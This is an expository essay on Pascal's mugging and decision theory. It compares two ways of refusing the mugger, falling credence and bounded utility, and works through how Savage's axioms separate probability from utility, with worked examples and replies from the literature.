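# Payoff-dependent probabilities and the separation of belief from value

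## The promise of a vast reward and two ways to refuse it

Decision theory studies how people should choose when they do not know what their choices will lead to. The standard theory considers how likely a person believes each result is and, separately, how much she values it. It then multiplies the two, so a small chance of something excellent can be worth as much as a fair chance of something moderately good.

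Multiplying probability by value works well for decisions about umbrellas and insurance, but badly when a stranger promises an enormous reward. Hardly anyone would hand over a wallet in return for a promise of a million happy years, yet the multiplication can favour doing so. A person who refuses can defend the choice by appealing to belief (nobody who promises that much will deliver) or to value (beyond some point, more hardly matters). It is not obvious that these defences are different, although they sound it.

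### Credence, utility and expected utility

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. To find an option's expected utility, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the credence that it will come about, then adds up the results. The utility scale is set so that the person's choices maximise expected utility.

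The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Rain and no rain are the *states*, the ways the world may be. Taking the umbrella and leaving it are the *acts*, each of which assigns an outcome to each state. She can end up dry but encumbered, wet, or dry and free, and these are the *outcomes*. Her credence in rain is 0.6. If the utilities are 5 for encumbered, 0 for wet and 10 for dry and free, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same ranking, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so she should leave it.

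So the distances between utilities matter, not only their order. But the zero point and the unit are conventions, as with temperature. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, changes no choice.

### Pascal's mugging

The puzzle takes its name from Pascal's Wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that even a slight chance of an infinite reward in heaven justifies a religious life. The blog post *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a version with finite stakes. A stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he is given five dollars.

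The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 3 cubed, or 27. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in all. The stranger's number, 3↑↑↑↑3, has one more arrow.

Yudkowsky argued that under Solomonoff induction, a well-known way of assigning probabilities, the probability of such a threat is not small enough to offset the stakes. Solomonoff induction is a formal version of Occam's razor that halves a hypothesis's probability for every additional bit in the shortest computer program that specifies it. A short program can specify 3↑↑↑↑3, so the stakes can grow enormously while the probability barely changes. If the probability were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as there are letters in the Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give, for practical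 purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky worried about an artificial intelligence that would act on this calculation, where a human would dismiss the threat. He offered no solution, and wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) recasts the argument as a dialogue and replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal twice the value of his wallet tomorrow if he hands it over now. Pascal declines, and declines again when the mugger offers ten times its value. Asked how likely the mugger is to keep his word, Pascal says perhaps 1 in 1,000. The wallet holds 10 livres, so the mugger offers 2,000 times as much, or 20,000 livres. By Pascal's estimate, that offer has an expected value of 20 livres, twice what he would give up.

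Pascal answers that his figure of 1 in 1,000 was for a promise of 100 livres, and he rates the chance of getting 20,000 much lower: "I doubt you even have that much money." Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, a reply to Bostrom in the same journal, remarks that the mugger raises no objection to this. Instead, the mugger claims magical powers and asks for Pascal's credence that he has them and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion.

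Given that answer, a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the exchange exactly fair, because the contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal has already admitted that he measures utility in happy days, that 2,000 of them are twice as good as 1,000, and that there is no upper limit, so his expected return is 100 happy days in exchange for one. He can find no mistake in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

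The argument doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If Pascal loses an amount of utility *c* by giving up the wallet, and his credence that the mugger will deliver is some fixed *p* greater than zero, then any promise worth more than *c*/*p* makes the deal attractive. If *p* is smaller, the mugger can simply promise more. Pascal also tries objecting to infinity, a common complaint about the Wager, but this fails because the mugger claims only finite powers.

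But the argument works only if Pascal's credence stays the same as the promised reward grows and his utility keeps growing with the reward. He could have rejected either condition.

### Lowering the credence, or capping the utility

In his first reply, about the 20,000 livres, Pascal refuses to hold his credence fixed. A *payoff-dependent credence* is one that varies with how much a person stands to gain or lose if the proposition is true. A *falling-credence agent* is someone whose utility has no ceiling but whose credence in a promise shrinks as the promised payoff grows. Baumann also answers the mugger this way, arguing that no single probability covers every promise and that the larger the sum, the less likely the payment.

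A falling credence protects Pascal only if it falls fast enough as the promised reward grows. To turn down the 20,000 livres, he only needs a credence below 1 in 2,000, which is half his original figure. But if his credence halves each time the mugger quadruples the offer, the expected payment doubles each time, and Pascal eventually pays. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on the website gwern.net, compares the possible rates and finds that a probability that shrinks more slowly than the reward grows only postpones the mugging. The expected value of a promise stays bounded only if the probability shrinks at least in proportion to the reward's growth. By that standard, if Pascal gives 1 in 1,000 to a promise of 100 livres, he should give no more than 1 in 200,000 to a promise of 20,000.

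The alternative is to leave the credence alone and deny that utility keeps growing with the reward. A utility function is *bounded* if it has a finite ceiling. (To answer Yudkowsky's version, which is a threat, it also needs a finite floor.) A *bounded-utility agent* has ordinary credences and a bounded utility function. She may find the mugger's promise fairly plausible for a promise of its kind and still keep her wallet, because she considers a quadrillion happy days not much better than some much smaller number.

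Bounded utility is a stronger assumption than diminishing marginal utility, the familiar idea that extra money matters less to the rich. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that paying 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 could be reasonable for a rich man but unreasonable for a pauper, since each further ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. But utility can grow ever more slowly and still exceed any limit. Suppose the utility of *x* happy days were the square root of *x*, and a mugger with a credibility of 1 in 1,000 asked for something worth one unit of utility. He would have to promise more than a million days, rather than the 1,001 that would be enough if each day added one unit. He could make the larger promise just as easily.

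In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) call a theory reckless if, for any sure good, however large, and any probability, however tiny, there is some finite payoff such that the tiny chance of it is better than the sure good. Someone who ranks options by expected value is reckless exactly when the value she assigns to outcomes has no upper limit. She therefore needs such a limit to avoid recklessness when the probabilities are given.

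The ceiling has its own drawback. In Beckstead and Thomas's story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, and then keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Someone who values years without limit takes every swap, and after 50,000 swaps holds a ticket with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

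If the dying person has a bounded utility function, such as *u*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*) for *x* years, her expected utility is 0.5 at the start, about 0.908 after one swap, 0.988 after two and 0.9960 after three. A fourth swap would lower it to 0.9959, so she stops at 1,000 years. She turns down 10,000 years to avoid a 0.1 per cent drop in the probability, and she would turn down any larger number of years on the same terms. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, and they find it hard to believe for many kinds of goods. They are even more doubtful about a lower bound on utility, since further years of misery do not seem to get less bad.

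### Why the two refusals look alike

In an expected utility calculation, a promise with one possible reward contributes a single number, the credence multiplied by the utility. Either factor can make that number low, so a promise that a person does not believe can score the same as one that she half believes but hardly cares about.

Suppose a stranger offers an agent with bounded utility *x* units of some good, where *x* is at least 0. Her credence that the stranger will deliver is 1/1000, whatever the size of *x*, and her utility for the good is *u*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*). This function starts at 0, reaches one half at *x* = 1, and approaches 1 but never reaches it. (The ceiling of 1 is arbitrary because the unit of utility is a convention.) The offer is therefore worth *x*/(1 + *x*) divided by 1,000 to her, which is always less than 0.001.

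For the falling-credence agent, *x* units of the good have utility *x*. His credence that the stranger will pay is 1/1000 divided by (1 + *x*), which is close to the ordinary 1/1000 for very small offers and nearly inversely proportional to the reward for large ones. Multiplying this credence by the utility *x* again gives *x*/(1 + *x*) divided by 1,000.

| Units promised | Bounded-utility agent: credence × utility | Falling-credence agent: credence × utility | Value of the offer to either |
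|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1,000 × 0.5 | 1/2,000 × 1 | 0.0005 |
| 9 | 1/1,000 × 0.9 | 1/10,000 × 9 | 0.0009 |
| 99 | 1/1,000 × 0.99 | 1/100,000 × 99 | 0.00099 |
| 999,999 | 1/1,000 × 0.999999 | 1/1,000,000,000 × 999,999 | just under 0.001 |

Suppose each of them would lose 0.002 units of utility by giving up the wallet. Both refuse, however much the stranger promises. If the wallet is worth only 0.0005 units, both accept as soon as the stranger promises more than one unit. Someone who combined the fixed credence of 1/1000 with utility at face value would hand over the more valuable wallet for any promise above two units, so a bystander could tell her apart from the other two. The bystander could not tell those two apart from each other by their answers to this one offer.

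All of this concerns an isolated offer and assumes, for convenience, that losing the wallet matters equally to both. But people make many other choices, and the same credences and utilities must apply to all of them.

### Three questions

The falling-credence agent may conflict with the most influential theory of choice under uncertainty, which the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), Savage distinguishes states from outcomes in order to separate beliefs, which are about states, from desires, which are about outcomes. One of his axioms requires, roughly, that the size of a prize not affect which of two events a person thinks more likely. Pascal seems to violate this axiom when he hears a larger sum and lowers his credence. Yet what he says about the mugger's purse is sensible, and it would be odd if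 a theory of rational choice forbade it. So we need to know whether falling credence violates Savage's separation of probability from utility or only appears to.

The two agents agree about the stranger's offer because their credences and utilities were chosen to make them agree. They might still choose differently if they could bet on other things or win the same goods in other ways. If they would, then falling credence and bounded utility are rival accounts of how a person will act, and one could in principle find out which is true of her. If they would agree on every choice, the two accounts are different *representations* of the same preferences. A representation is a pair of probability and utility, with a rule for combining them, that reproduces the preferences.

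Even if the two refusals lead to the same choices, one is a claim about the world and the other is a claim about what a person values. In his original post, Yudkowsky considered giving a lower probability to any hypothesis that requires an enormous amount of computation, which would justify refusing the mugger. But he then asked whether such hypotheses are in fact less likely, and whether he should conclude that the galaxies are little lights on a painted backdrop because a backdrop takes less computing. That question doesn't apply to a ceiling on utility, at least not in the same form. If Pascal doubts that the mugger has the money, the mugger might prove him wrong by opening a chest of gold, but the chest wouldn't bear on Pascal's statement that he has no use for that many happy days.

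## What Savage's axioms say about probability and utility

Savage began with a person's preferences among options rather than with probabilities and utilities. He laid down seven conditions for those preferences and proved that anyone who meets the conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. The separation of belief from value depends mainly on three of them, which he labelled P2, P3 and P4. Pascal's answer about the 20,000 livres seems to violate P4.

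### States, acts and outcomes

In *Foundations of Statistics*, the second edition of his 1954 book, Savage (1972) explains his terms with the example of a man making an omelette. The man's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he offers to finish making the omelette. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies beside the bowl. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away.

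| Act | If the egg is good | If the egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

An act assigns an outcome to each state, so each row of the table in the umbrella example is an act. Savage's states must include everything relevant to the decision, and his outcomes, which he calls "consequences", can be anything that may happen to the person. An event is a set of states.

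The man might not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette. Savage would then use four states, because the egg may be good or rotten and a rotten egg may or may not spoil the rest. The mugger's promise needs the same treatment. Whether he keeps his word is part of the state, and the happy days are part of the outcome. Handing over the wallet yields the happy days in some states and an empty pocket in the others. In each state, the person is certain to get the outcome that the act assigns to it, so any doubt about the mugger has to appear in the probabilities of the states.

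Savage's theory covers many more acts than a person could perform. In the omelette example, two states and six outcomes give 36 possible acts, including one that produces a six-egg omelette only if the sixth egg is rotten, but the man can perform only three of them. Schmeidler and Wakker describe the remaining acts in such a problem as merely conceivable in *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation* (1990), but Savage's axiom P1 requires the person to rank them too. Her ranking must be complete, meaning that of any two acts she considers one at least as good as the other. It must also be transitive, meaning that if she ranks *f* at least as high as *g* and *g* at least as high as *h*, she ranks *f* at least as high as *h*.

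Savage allowed that one could read the axioms as a crude psychological theory, but he mainly wanted to use them, like the rules of logic, to check his own decisions for consistency.

### The three axioms that separate belief from value

The letters *f*, *g* and *h* stand for acts, *x* and *y* for outcomes, and capital letters for events. The sign ≽ means "is at least as good as" and ≻ means "is better than", both in the person's own view. The act *fEh* has the same outcomes as *f* if *E* happens and as *h* if it doesn't. The act *xEy* gives *x* if *E* happens and *y* otherwise.

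**P2, the sure-thing principle.** A businessman is considering whether to buy a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he buys. Savage called this reasoning the sure-thing principle, but thought it too loose to serve as an axiom because it refers to what the man would do if he knew who would win. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, point out that Savage used the principle to motivate both P2 and P3, although nearly all decision theorists now use the name for P2 alone.

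P2 itself mentions only preferences among acts. If two acts have the same outcomes outside some event, it doesn't matter what those shared outcomes are:

*fEh* ≽ *gEh* exactly when *fEh′* ≽ *gEh′*.

Suppose two raffle tickets both win a book if it rains tomorrow. If it stays dry, one wins a picnic hamper and the other a cinema seat. P2 requires that someone who prefers the hamper ticket still prefer it if both tickets win £50 instead of a book when it rains. Since her ranking doesn't depend on what both tickets win if it rains, we can speak of her preference between them *given* that it stays dry, and likewise for other acts and events. Baccelli and Hartmann report that, of the axioms about uncertainty, P2 is the one theorists most often dispute as a requirement of rationality.

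**P3, the same ranking in every state.** Learning that an event has happened should not change which outcomes a person prefers. Call an event null if she treats it as practically impossible, so that what happens in it never affects her choices. Then for any event *E* that is not null,

*x* ≽ *y* exactly when *xEh* ≽ *yEh*.

If she prefers a hamper to a cinema seat, she must prefer a ticket that gives her the hamper on dry days to an otherwise identical ticket that gives her the cinema seat on those days.

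Savage considered an apparent counterexample to P3. Someone going on a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. She prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if she learned that the picnic would be nowhere near water. Savage replied that outcomes in his sense are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach fiddling with a new racket while the friends swim, not owning a bathing suit. He thought the ranking of such outcomes would stay the same whatever she learned about the picnic's location. So P3 is partly a constraint on preferences and partly an instruction to describe outcomes fully enough that it holds.

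Hartmann (2020), in *Savage's P3 is Redundant*, proved that Savage's other six axioms imply P3, which had gone unnoticed for more than sixty years. Harju, Liesiö and Virtanen (2023) showed that none of those six follows from the other five. P3 remains a requirement of the theory even if it is dropped from the list, since anyone who satisfies the other six axioms also satisfies P3.

**P4, the same bet whatever the prize.** Someone takes a brown egg and a white egg from the icebox. Savage proposes to find out which he thinks more likely to be good by offering him a dollar if he picks an egg and it turns out to be good. The experimenter will swap both eggs for good ones in any case, so the man has nothing else at stake. If he picks the brown egg, it is natural to say that he thinks the brown egg more likely to be good. This assumes that he would pick the same egg for a different prize, and P4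 makes the assumption explicit. If *x* ≻ *y* and *x′* ≻ *y′*, then

*xAy* ≽ *xBy* exactly when *x′Ay′* ≽ *x′By′*.

Savage thought it would be unreasonable for the man to switch eggs because the prize had fallen from a dollar to a penny. He admitted one exception, that the man might switch if the prize rose from a penny to a dollar, because a penny hadn't been worth careful thought. Savage dealt with this by pretending that thinking takes no effort, though he knew this is far from true of complicated decisions.

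### From bets to probabilities, and from probabilities to utilities

Axiom P4 allows Savage to define "more probable" in terms of bets. For a given person, *A* is more probable than *B* if she would rather stake a prize on *A* than on *B*. P4 ensures that her choice doesn't depend on which prize is staked, and P5 ensures that there is a prize to stake by requiring her to prefer at least one outcome to another.

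The resulting order of events behaves as an order of probabilities should. Suppose that *D* cannot happen together with *A* or with *B*. If she would rather bet on *A* than on *B*, she would also rather bet on "*A* or *D*" than on "*B* or *D*". Adding *D* makes both bets pay the prize in the states where *D* happens, and by P2, outcomes that the two bets share don't affect which one she prefers.

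To derive numerical probabilities, Savage needs events improbable enough to measure the others with, and an early form of his axiom P6 supplies them. If *B* is less probable than *C*, the person can divide all the states into finitely many events, each so improbable that its union with *B* is still less probable than *C*. Savage found this easy to accept because anyone can pick a coin and imagine tossing it enough times that every particular sequence of heads and tails is very improbable.

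Suppose she thinks a coin is fair and imagines ten tosses, which have 1,024 possible sequences. If she would rather bet on rain than on any 614 of the sequences, but prefers a bet on any 615 of them to a bet on rain, then her probability for rain lies between 614/1,024 and 615/1,024, or between 0.5996 and 0.6006. More tosses narrow the gap. Savage's general construction divides the states into *n* events of roughly equal probability, counts how many of them together are no more probable than rain, divides by *n*, and takes the limit as *n* grows. He proved that exactly one probability function agrees with her ranking of events by probability.

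Savage derives utility after probability. Once he has the probabilities, he can treat an act with finitely many outcomes as a lottery with known chances and use the theorem about lotteries that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Schmeidler and Wakker call that theorem a major step in his proof.

We can measure how much a person values a prize by the gambles she will accept. The scale gives £0 a utility of 0 and £100 a utility of 1. If she is indifferent between £40 for certain and a 0.6 chance of £100, then £40 has utility 0.6. If she is indifferent between £100 for certain and a 0.25 chance of £1,000, then £1,000 has utility 4, because 0.25 × 4 = 1. Her utility has no upper limit if, however small the chance of winning, some prize is good enough that she would take that chance of it over £100 for certain.

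The full version of P6 applies to acts as well as events. As Frahm and Hartmann (2023) state it in *Erratum to “Savage’s P3 Is Redundant”*, if *f* ≻ *g*, then for any outcome *x*, the states can be divided finely enough that *f* remains better than *g* when *x* replaces either act's outcomes in any one piece. An infinitely good outcome would violate this, because even the smallest chance of it would make *g* better than *f*. P6 therefore excludes the heaven of Pascal's original Wager, but it allows the mugger's promises, which are finite, because the states can be divided more finely as the promised reward grows.

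### A violation of P4

Suppose a man can bet either on Rovers winning tomorrow's match (*A*) or on drawing a red card from a shuffled pack (*B*). If he loses, he gets nothing. He bets on Rovers when the prize is £10, but on the red card when it is £1 million.

Let *p* be his probability function and *u* his utility function. If he maximises expected utility, his choice at £10 means that

*p*(*A*)*u*(£10) + (1 − *p*(*A*))*u*(£0) > *p*(*B*)*u*(£10) + (1 − *p*(*B*))*u*(£0),

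which simplifies to

(*p*(*A*) − *p*(*B*)) × (*u*(£10) − *u*(£0)) > 0.

He prefers £10 to nothing, so *p*(*A*) must be greater than *p*(*B*). The same calculation for £1 million gives

(*p*(*A*) − *p*(*B*)) × (*u*(£1 million) − *u*(£0)) < 0.

He also prefers £1 million to nothing, so *p*(*A*) must be less than *p*(*B*). No probability function can satisfy both conditions.

Changing the utility function doesn't help. All that matters in each calculation is that the prize is better than nothing, so *u* may rise steeply, flatten out or stop just short of a ceiling without removing the contradiction. Letting his credence vary with the prize does help. If his credence in a red card is always 0.5, while his credence in a Rovers win is 0.6 when £10 is at stake and 0.4 when £1 million is at stake, both choices maximise expected utility. In this example, then, a payoff-dependent credence produces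 choices that a ceiling on utility cannot. (A state-dependent utility could also produce them, if he cared less about a million pounds after a Rovers win.)

The example depends on his betting on the same match and the same pack of cards each time, with only the prize changing. P4 does not stop someone from giving different probabilities to different events.

### One probability and one scale of utility

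Savage's theorem has two parts. The existence part is that if a person's preferences satisfy all his axioms, there are a probability function *P* and a utility function *u* such that, for any acts *f* and *g*,

*f* ≽ *g* exactly when the expected utility of *f* is at least that of *g*.

With finitely many states *s*, the expected utility of *f* would be the sum of *P*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)) over all states. P6 requires infinitely many states, so expected utility is an integral instead.

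For the uniqueness part, suppose that *Q* and *v* also represent her preferences by expected utility, that *v* gives each outcome the same utility in every state, and that the same *Q* and *v* are used to evaluate every act. Then *Q* = *P*, and *v* = *au* + *b* for some positive number *a* and some number *b*. So under these conditions there is exactly one probability function, and utility is fixed except for its unit and zero point.

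Uniqueness requires both conditions on *Q* and *v*. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, calls the usual statement of the uniqueness result correct but significantly incomplete, because infinitely many other pairs fit the same preferences if utility may vary with the state, or if probability and utility may vary together with the act.

P3 and P4 do not guarantee that utility is the same in every state. They require a person to rank outcomes the same way in every state and to bet the same way for every prize, but she could satisfy both even if every difference in utility were twice as large in one state as in another. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) cites the economist Edi Karni as a source for the resulting diagnosis that the uniqueness of the probability rests on a convention that utility does not depend on the state, which the axioms do not imply. Savage's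 axioms therefore rule out changing one's bet with the prize, but they do not by themselves show that *P* is what a consistent person really believes.

### Why the full axioms put a ceiling on utility

The axioms P1 to P6 yield expected utility for acts with finitely many possible outcomes, and they leave utility free to grow without limit. Savage added P7 to deal with acts that have infinitely many. In the notation of Wakker (2020), in *Fishburn’s (1970) P7 Implies Savage’s (1954) P7*, where *g*(*s*) is the outcome of *g* in state *s*, the axiom is that, given any event *E*,

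if *f* ≽ *g*(*s*) for every state *s* in *E*, then *f* ≽ *g*,

and the same with both preferences reversed. So if someone would be at least as happy with her own lottery ticket as with any single prize that a friend's ticket might pay, she must not prefer the friend's ticket.

Adding P7 to the other axioms forces utility to be bounded, which Savage had not foreseen. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker, 1993) reports that Savage and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn discovered this later. Fishburn set out the result in *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970), and Savage acknowledged it in a footnote to the 1972 edition of his book.

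The argument uses a version of the St. Petersburg gamble, which Bernoulli discussed. A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads. In Bernoulli's game, the player receives 2 dollars if this happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one dollar to the expected payment, which is therefore infinite, yet Schmeidler and Wakker report that people would pay only 2 to 4 dollars to play. Bernoulli solved this by valuing money by its logarithm, which makes the game worth 4 dollars. But a logarithm, like a square root, grows without limit, so prizes that grow fast enough make the expected utility infinite again.

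Suppose, then, that a person's utility has no ceiling. There are outcomes good enough to make up a ticket whose prizes have *utilities* of 2, 4, 8 and so on. (If no outcome has exactly the right utility, a better one will do.) Call this the plain ticket. The contradiction takes three steps:

1. The plain ticket is better than any certain outcome. Take an outcome with a utility of 1,000, and compare it with a capped ticket whose prizes stop growing at the thousandth toss. The capped ticket has finitely many prizes and an expected utility of 1,001, so it is better than the certain outcome. The plain ticket pays at least as much as the capped one however the coin falls, so by P2 and P7 it is at least as good. A higher cap does the same for any other certain outcome.
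2. Now take an improved ticket, which pays a utility of 4 instead of 2 if the first toss is heads and is otherwise identical to the plain one. By P2 and P3, the improved ticket is better than the plain ticket.
3. Each prize on the improved ticket is a certain outcome once she has won it, and step 1 makes the plain ticket better than any certain outcome. By P7, the plain ticket is at least as good as the improved ticket, which contradicts step 2.

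So utility must have a ceiling, and the same argument with losses shows that it must have a floor.

This creates a problem for the falling-credence agent that is unrelated to P4. His utility is unbounded, so he cannot satisfy all of Savage's axioms. Shrinking his credence in strangers' promises, however quickly, does not help, because the axioms also apply to acts that attach prizes to coin tosses, and the chance that the first heads comes on the tenth toss is 1 in 1,024 however large the prize. The bounded-utility agent can satisfy all the axioms.

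How much this counts against unbounded utility depends on which axiom one would rather give up. Wakker notes that most writers had attributed the bound on utility to P6 and P7. He attributes it instead to the requirement in P1 that a person rank all acts. If utility is unbounded, some acts have infinite or undefined expected utility, and he knows of no sensible way to rank them all.

Wakker's own theorem therefore requires a person to rank only a smaller collection of acts, all of which turn out to have finite expected utility. He keeps Savage's other postulates, in some cases in a weaker form, and adds a condition called truncation-continuity. Roughly, if one act is better than another, it must stay better when its best outcomes are replaced by less extreme ones, provided the cut-off is high enough. Someone whose preferences meet these conditions can have unbounded utility and still maximise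 expected utility, even over acts whose utilities follow a normal distribution and so have no greatest value. Wakker also mentions an earlier paper by Toulet (1986) that weakens completeness, although he finds that it leaves many problems open.

The drawback is that Wakker's theorem does not cover the plain and improved tickets, so it doesn't rank them, although the improved ticket pays more if the first toss is heads and never pays less. Still, his result shows that separating probability from utility does not impose the ceiling, because one can keep P4, and with it a probability that doesn't depend on the prize, while letting utility grow without limit.

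### What the axioms leave open

All the axioms concern one person's preferences at one time. Savage wrote that his theory makes "no formal reference to time". The person chooses in advance a single plan that covers every situation that might arise. Savage called this ideal ridiculous if taken literally, since nobody can plan even a picnic that way. In practice people apply the theory to small, simplified problems, and he could give no general rule for choosing these problems.

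Savage extended the theorem to probabilities conditional on an event. Mongin (2019), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and Stochastic Independence*, notes that Savage proved these probabilities obey Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. But because the theory is timeless, the conditional probabilities belong to the agent's present plan. No axiom compares her preferences before a stranger speaks to her with her preferences afterwards.

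The axioms also don't require an agent's probabilities to come from Solomonoff induction, observed frequencies or any other particular source. As Mongin puts it, the theorem establishes only that a subjective probability exists and is unique, whatever its properties. Someone can satisfy every axiom whether they put the chance that a stranger will keep his promise at nine in ten or one in ten quadrillion.

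## Three ways a credence can depend on a payoff

Pascal's credence in the mugger's promise falls as the promised payoff grows, which seems to violate P4. But a credence can depend on a payoff in at least three ways.

Pascal may treat the size of a promise as evidence about whether the mugger will keep it. He may change his credence in an event because the prize attached to it has changed. Or he may, before seeing any evidence, assign lower credences to possibilities he would value more. P4 forbids only the second.

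### The size of a promise as evidence

Let *A* be the event that the mugger would pay 100 livres if he promised 100, and *B* the event that he would pay 20,000 if he promised 20,000. If he is honest but owns only 500 livres, *A* is true and *B* is false. P4 applies to bets on the same pair of events at different prizes. When the mugger raises his offer, the event changes from *A* to *B* along with the prize, so P4 does not apply to Pascal's answer.

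Suppose Pascal thinks that 1 in 100 such muggers is honest, that 1 in 10 of the honest ones owns at least 100 livres, and that 1 in 10,000 of the honest ones owns at least 20,000. His credence is then 1/1,000 in *A* and 1/1,000,000 in *B*. The larger offer has an expected payment of 0.02 livres, far less than the 10 livres in his wallet. He based these figures on how honest and how wealthy he thinks muggers are, and would have reached the same figures if he had no use for money.

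Magical powers make this harder. Let *U* be the event that the mugger can and will keep any promise, however large. Since *U* implies that he keeps every promise, Pascal's credence that he would keep any particular promise, before he names a figure, must be at least as high as Pascal's credence in *U*. Bostrom's mugger asks for Pascal's credence in *U*, and Pascal answers 1 in 10 quadrillion, so his credence in each promise must be at least that high. If Pascal wants his credence to keep falling towards zero, he must either give *U* zero credence or keep lowering his credence in *U* as the promises get bigger.

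*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue and explores the second option. In this version, the mugger concedes that Pascal may give one figure now and a lower one after hearing the promise, because the promise is new information. Hiller and Hasan also apply Bayes's rule to the mugging. Someone able to hand out quadrillions of happy days would have little reason to ask for a wallet, so the request is evidence that the mugger has no such power. Bostrom's mugger had claimed that his word should count at least slightly in his favour.

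Still, for the evidence to halve Pascal's very small credence in *U* whenever the promise doubles, the ratio of impostors to real magicians among people who would promise that much has to double each time. Perhaps it does, since an impostor can name a large number as easily as a small one. This guess about who makes which promises could be wrong, but it doesn't involve Pascal's values.

### What the replies to the mugger rely on

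Baumann begins his reply with a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would agree to go first. In a second version, the first player names *n*, the second names *m*, and the second wins if *m* × 1/*n* is greater than 1. This is the same game, and Pascal goes first when he states a credence of 1/*n* before hearing how much the mugger will promise.

The game explains why Pascal should wait, but not why a larger promise is less likely to come true. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* complains that Baumann offers little support for the latter claim beyond calling a payoff-independent probability "extremely implausible". The natural factual support is that large fortunes are rarer than small ones. Robin Hanson suggested a different factual reason: hardly anyone can be in a position to decide the fate of 20 quadrillion people, so a stranger's claim to have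 put you in that position should be correspondingly improbable.

In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), a blog post for the charity evaluator GiveWell, Holden Karnofsky criticises donors who rely entirely on explicit formulas whose inputs are often guesses. He argues that they should adjust the result for possible error using a Bayesian prior, meaning what they believed about such actions before they saw the estimate. He doubts that anyone can often do this by explicit calculation, but a simplified calculation shows how the adjustment could work against a mugger.

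Suppose the benefits of a certain kind of action are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone estimates that one of these actions will bring a benefit of *X*, and the error in the estimate is also normal, with standard deviation *s*. By Bayes's rule, the expected benefit is *X*/(1 + *s*²).

| Claimed benefit | Expected benefit if *s* = 1 | Expected benefit if *s* is as large as the claim |
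|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.001 |

A claim of 1,000 is worth 500 if the estimate is fairly precise and almost nothing if it is very rough. So a big claim is not discounted merely for being big. The mugger's claim belongs in the right-hand column because he offers no evidence except his word. *My notes on why we can’t take expected value estimates*, a reader's summary of the post, likewise describes it as a defence against arguments with thin evidence. (The figures also depend on a normal prior, which gives huge benefits practically no chance. Solomonoff induction gives them much more.)

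Karnofsky reposted GiveWell's *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)* on the forum LessWrong as a proposed solution to Pascal's mugging. He added there that the argument applies to estimates of any quantity, not just utility. The choice of quantity matters. Donors with different values can share a prior about the number of lives a charity saves. But if each donor applied the same normal prior to utility, someone who loves hens would be more sceptical of a report that a charity had rescued 1,000 hens than someone who doesn't care about them.

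*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) considers errors in Pascal's own probabilities. Pascal tells his friend Arnauld about the deal, and Arnauld asks how he will handle future muggers if he is bad at judging tiny probabilities. They start with a simple model in which half the muggers Pascal might meet have a 10⁻¹⁶ probability of being honest, given how they look, and the other half have a 10⁻²⁰ probability. Pascal can't tell them apart, so his estimate is a random choice between the two figures. Whichever he picks, he should plan with the average, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

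In this model, a mugger who hears Pascal's estimate *p* offers 1.5/*p* happy days for a wallet worth one happy day. If Pascal picks the higher probability, the offer is 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days but is really worth about 0.75 of a day, so he should plan to refuse. If he picks the lower one, the offer is 10,000 times as large, at 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, and is really worth more than 7,500, so he should plan to accept. Russell's Pascal calls this bizarre, but it follows from correcting the probabilities for error. We would expect the opposite if he were discounting the payoff.

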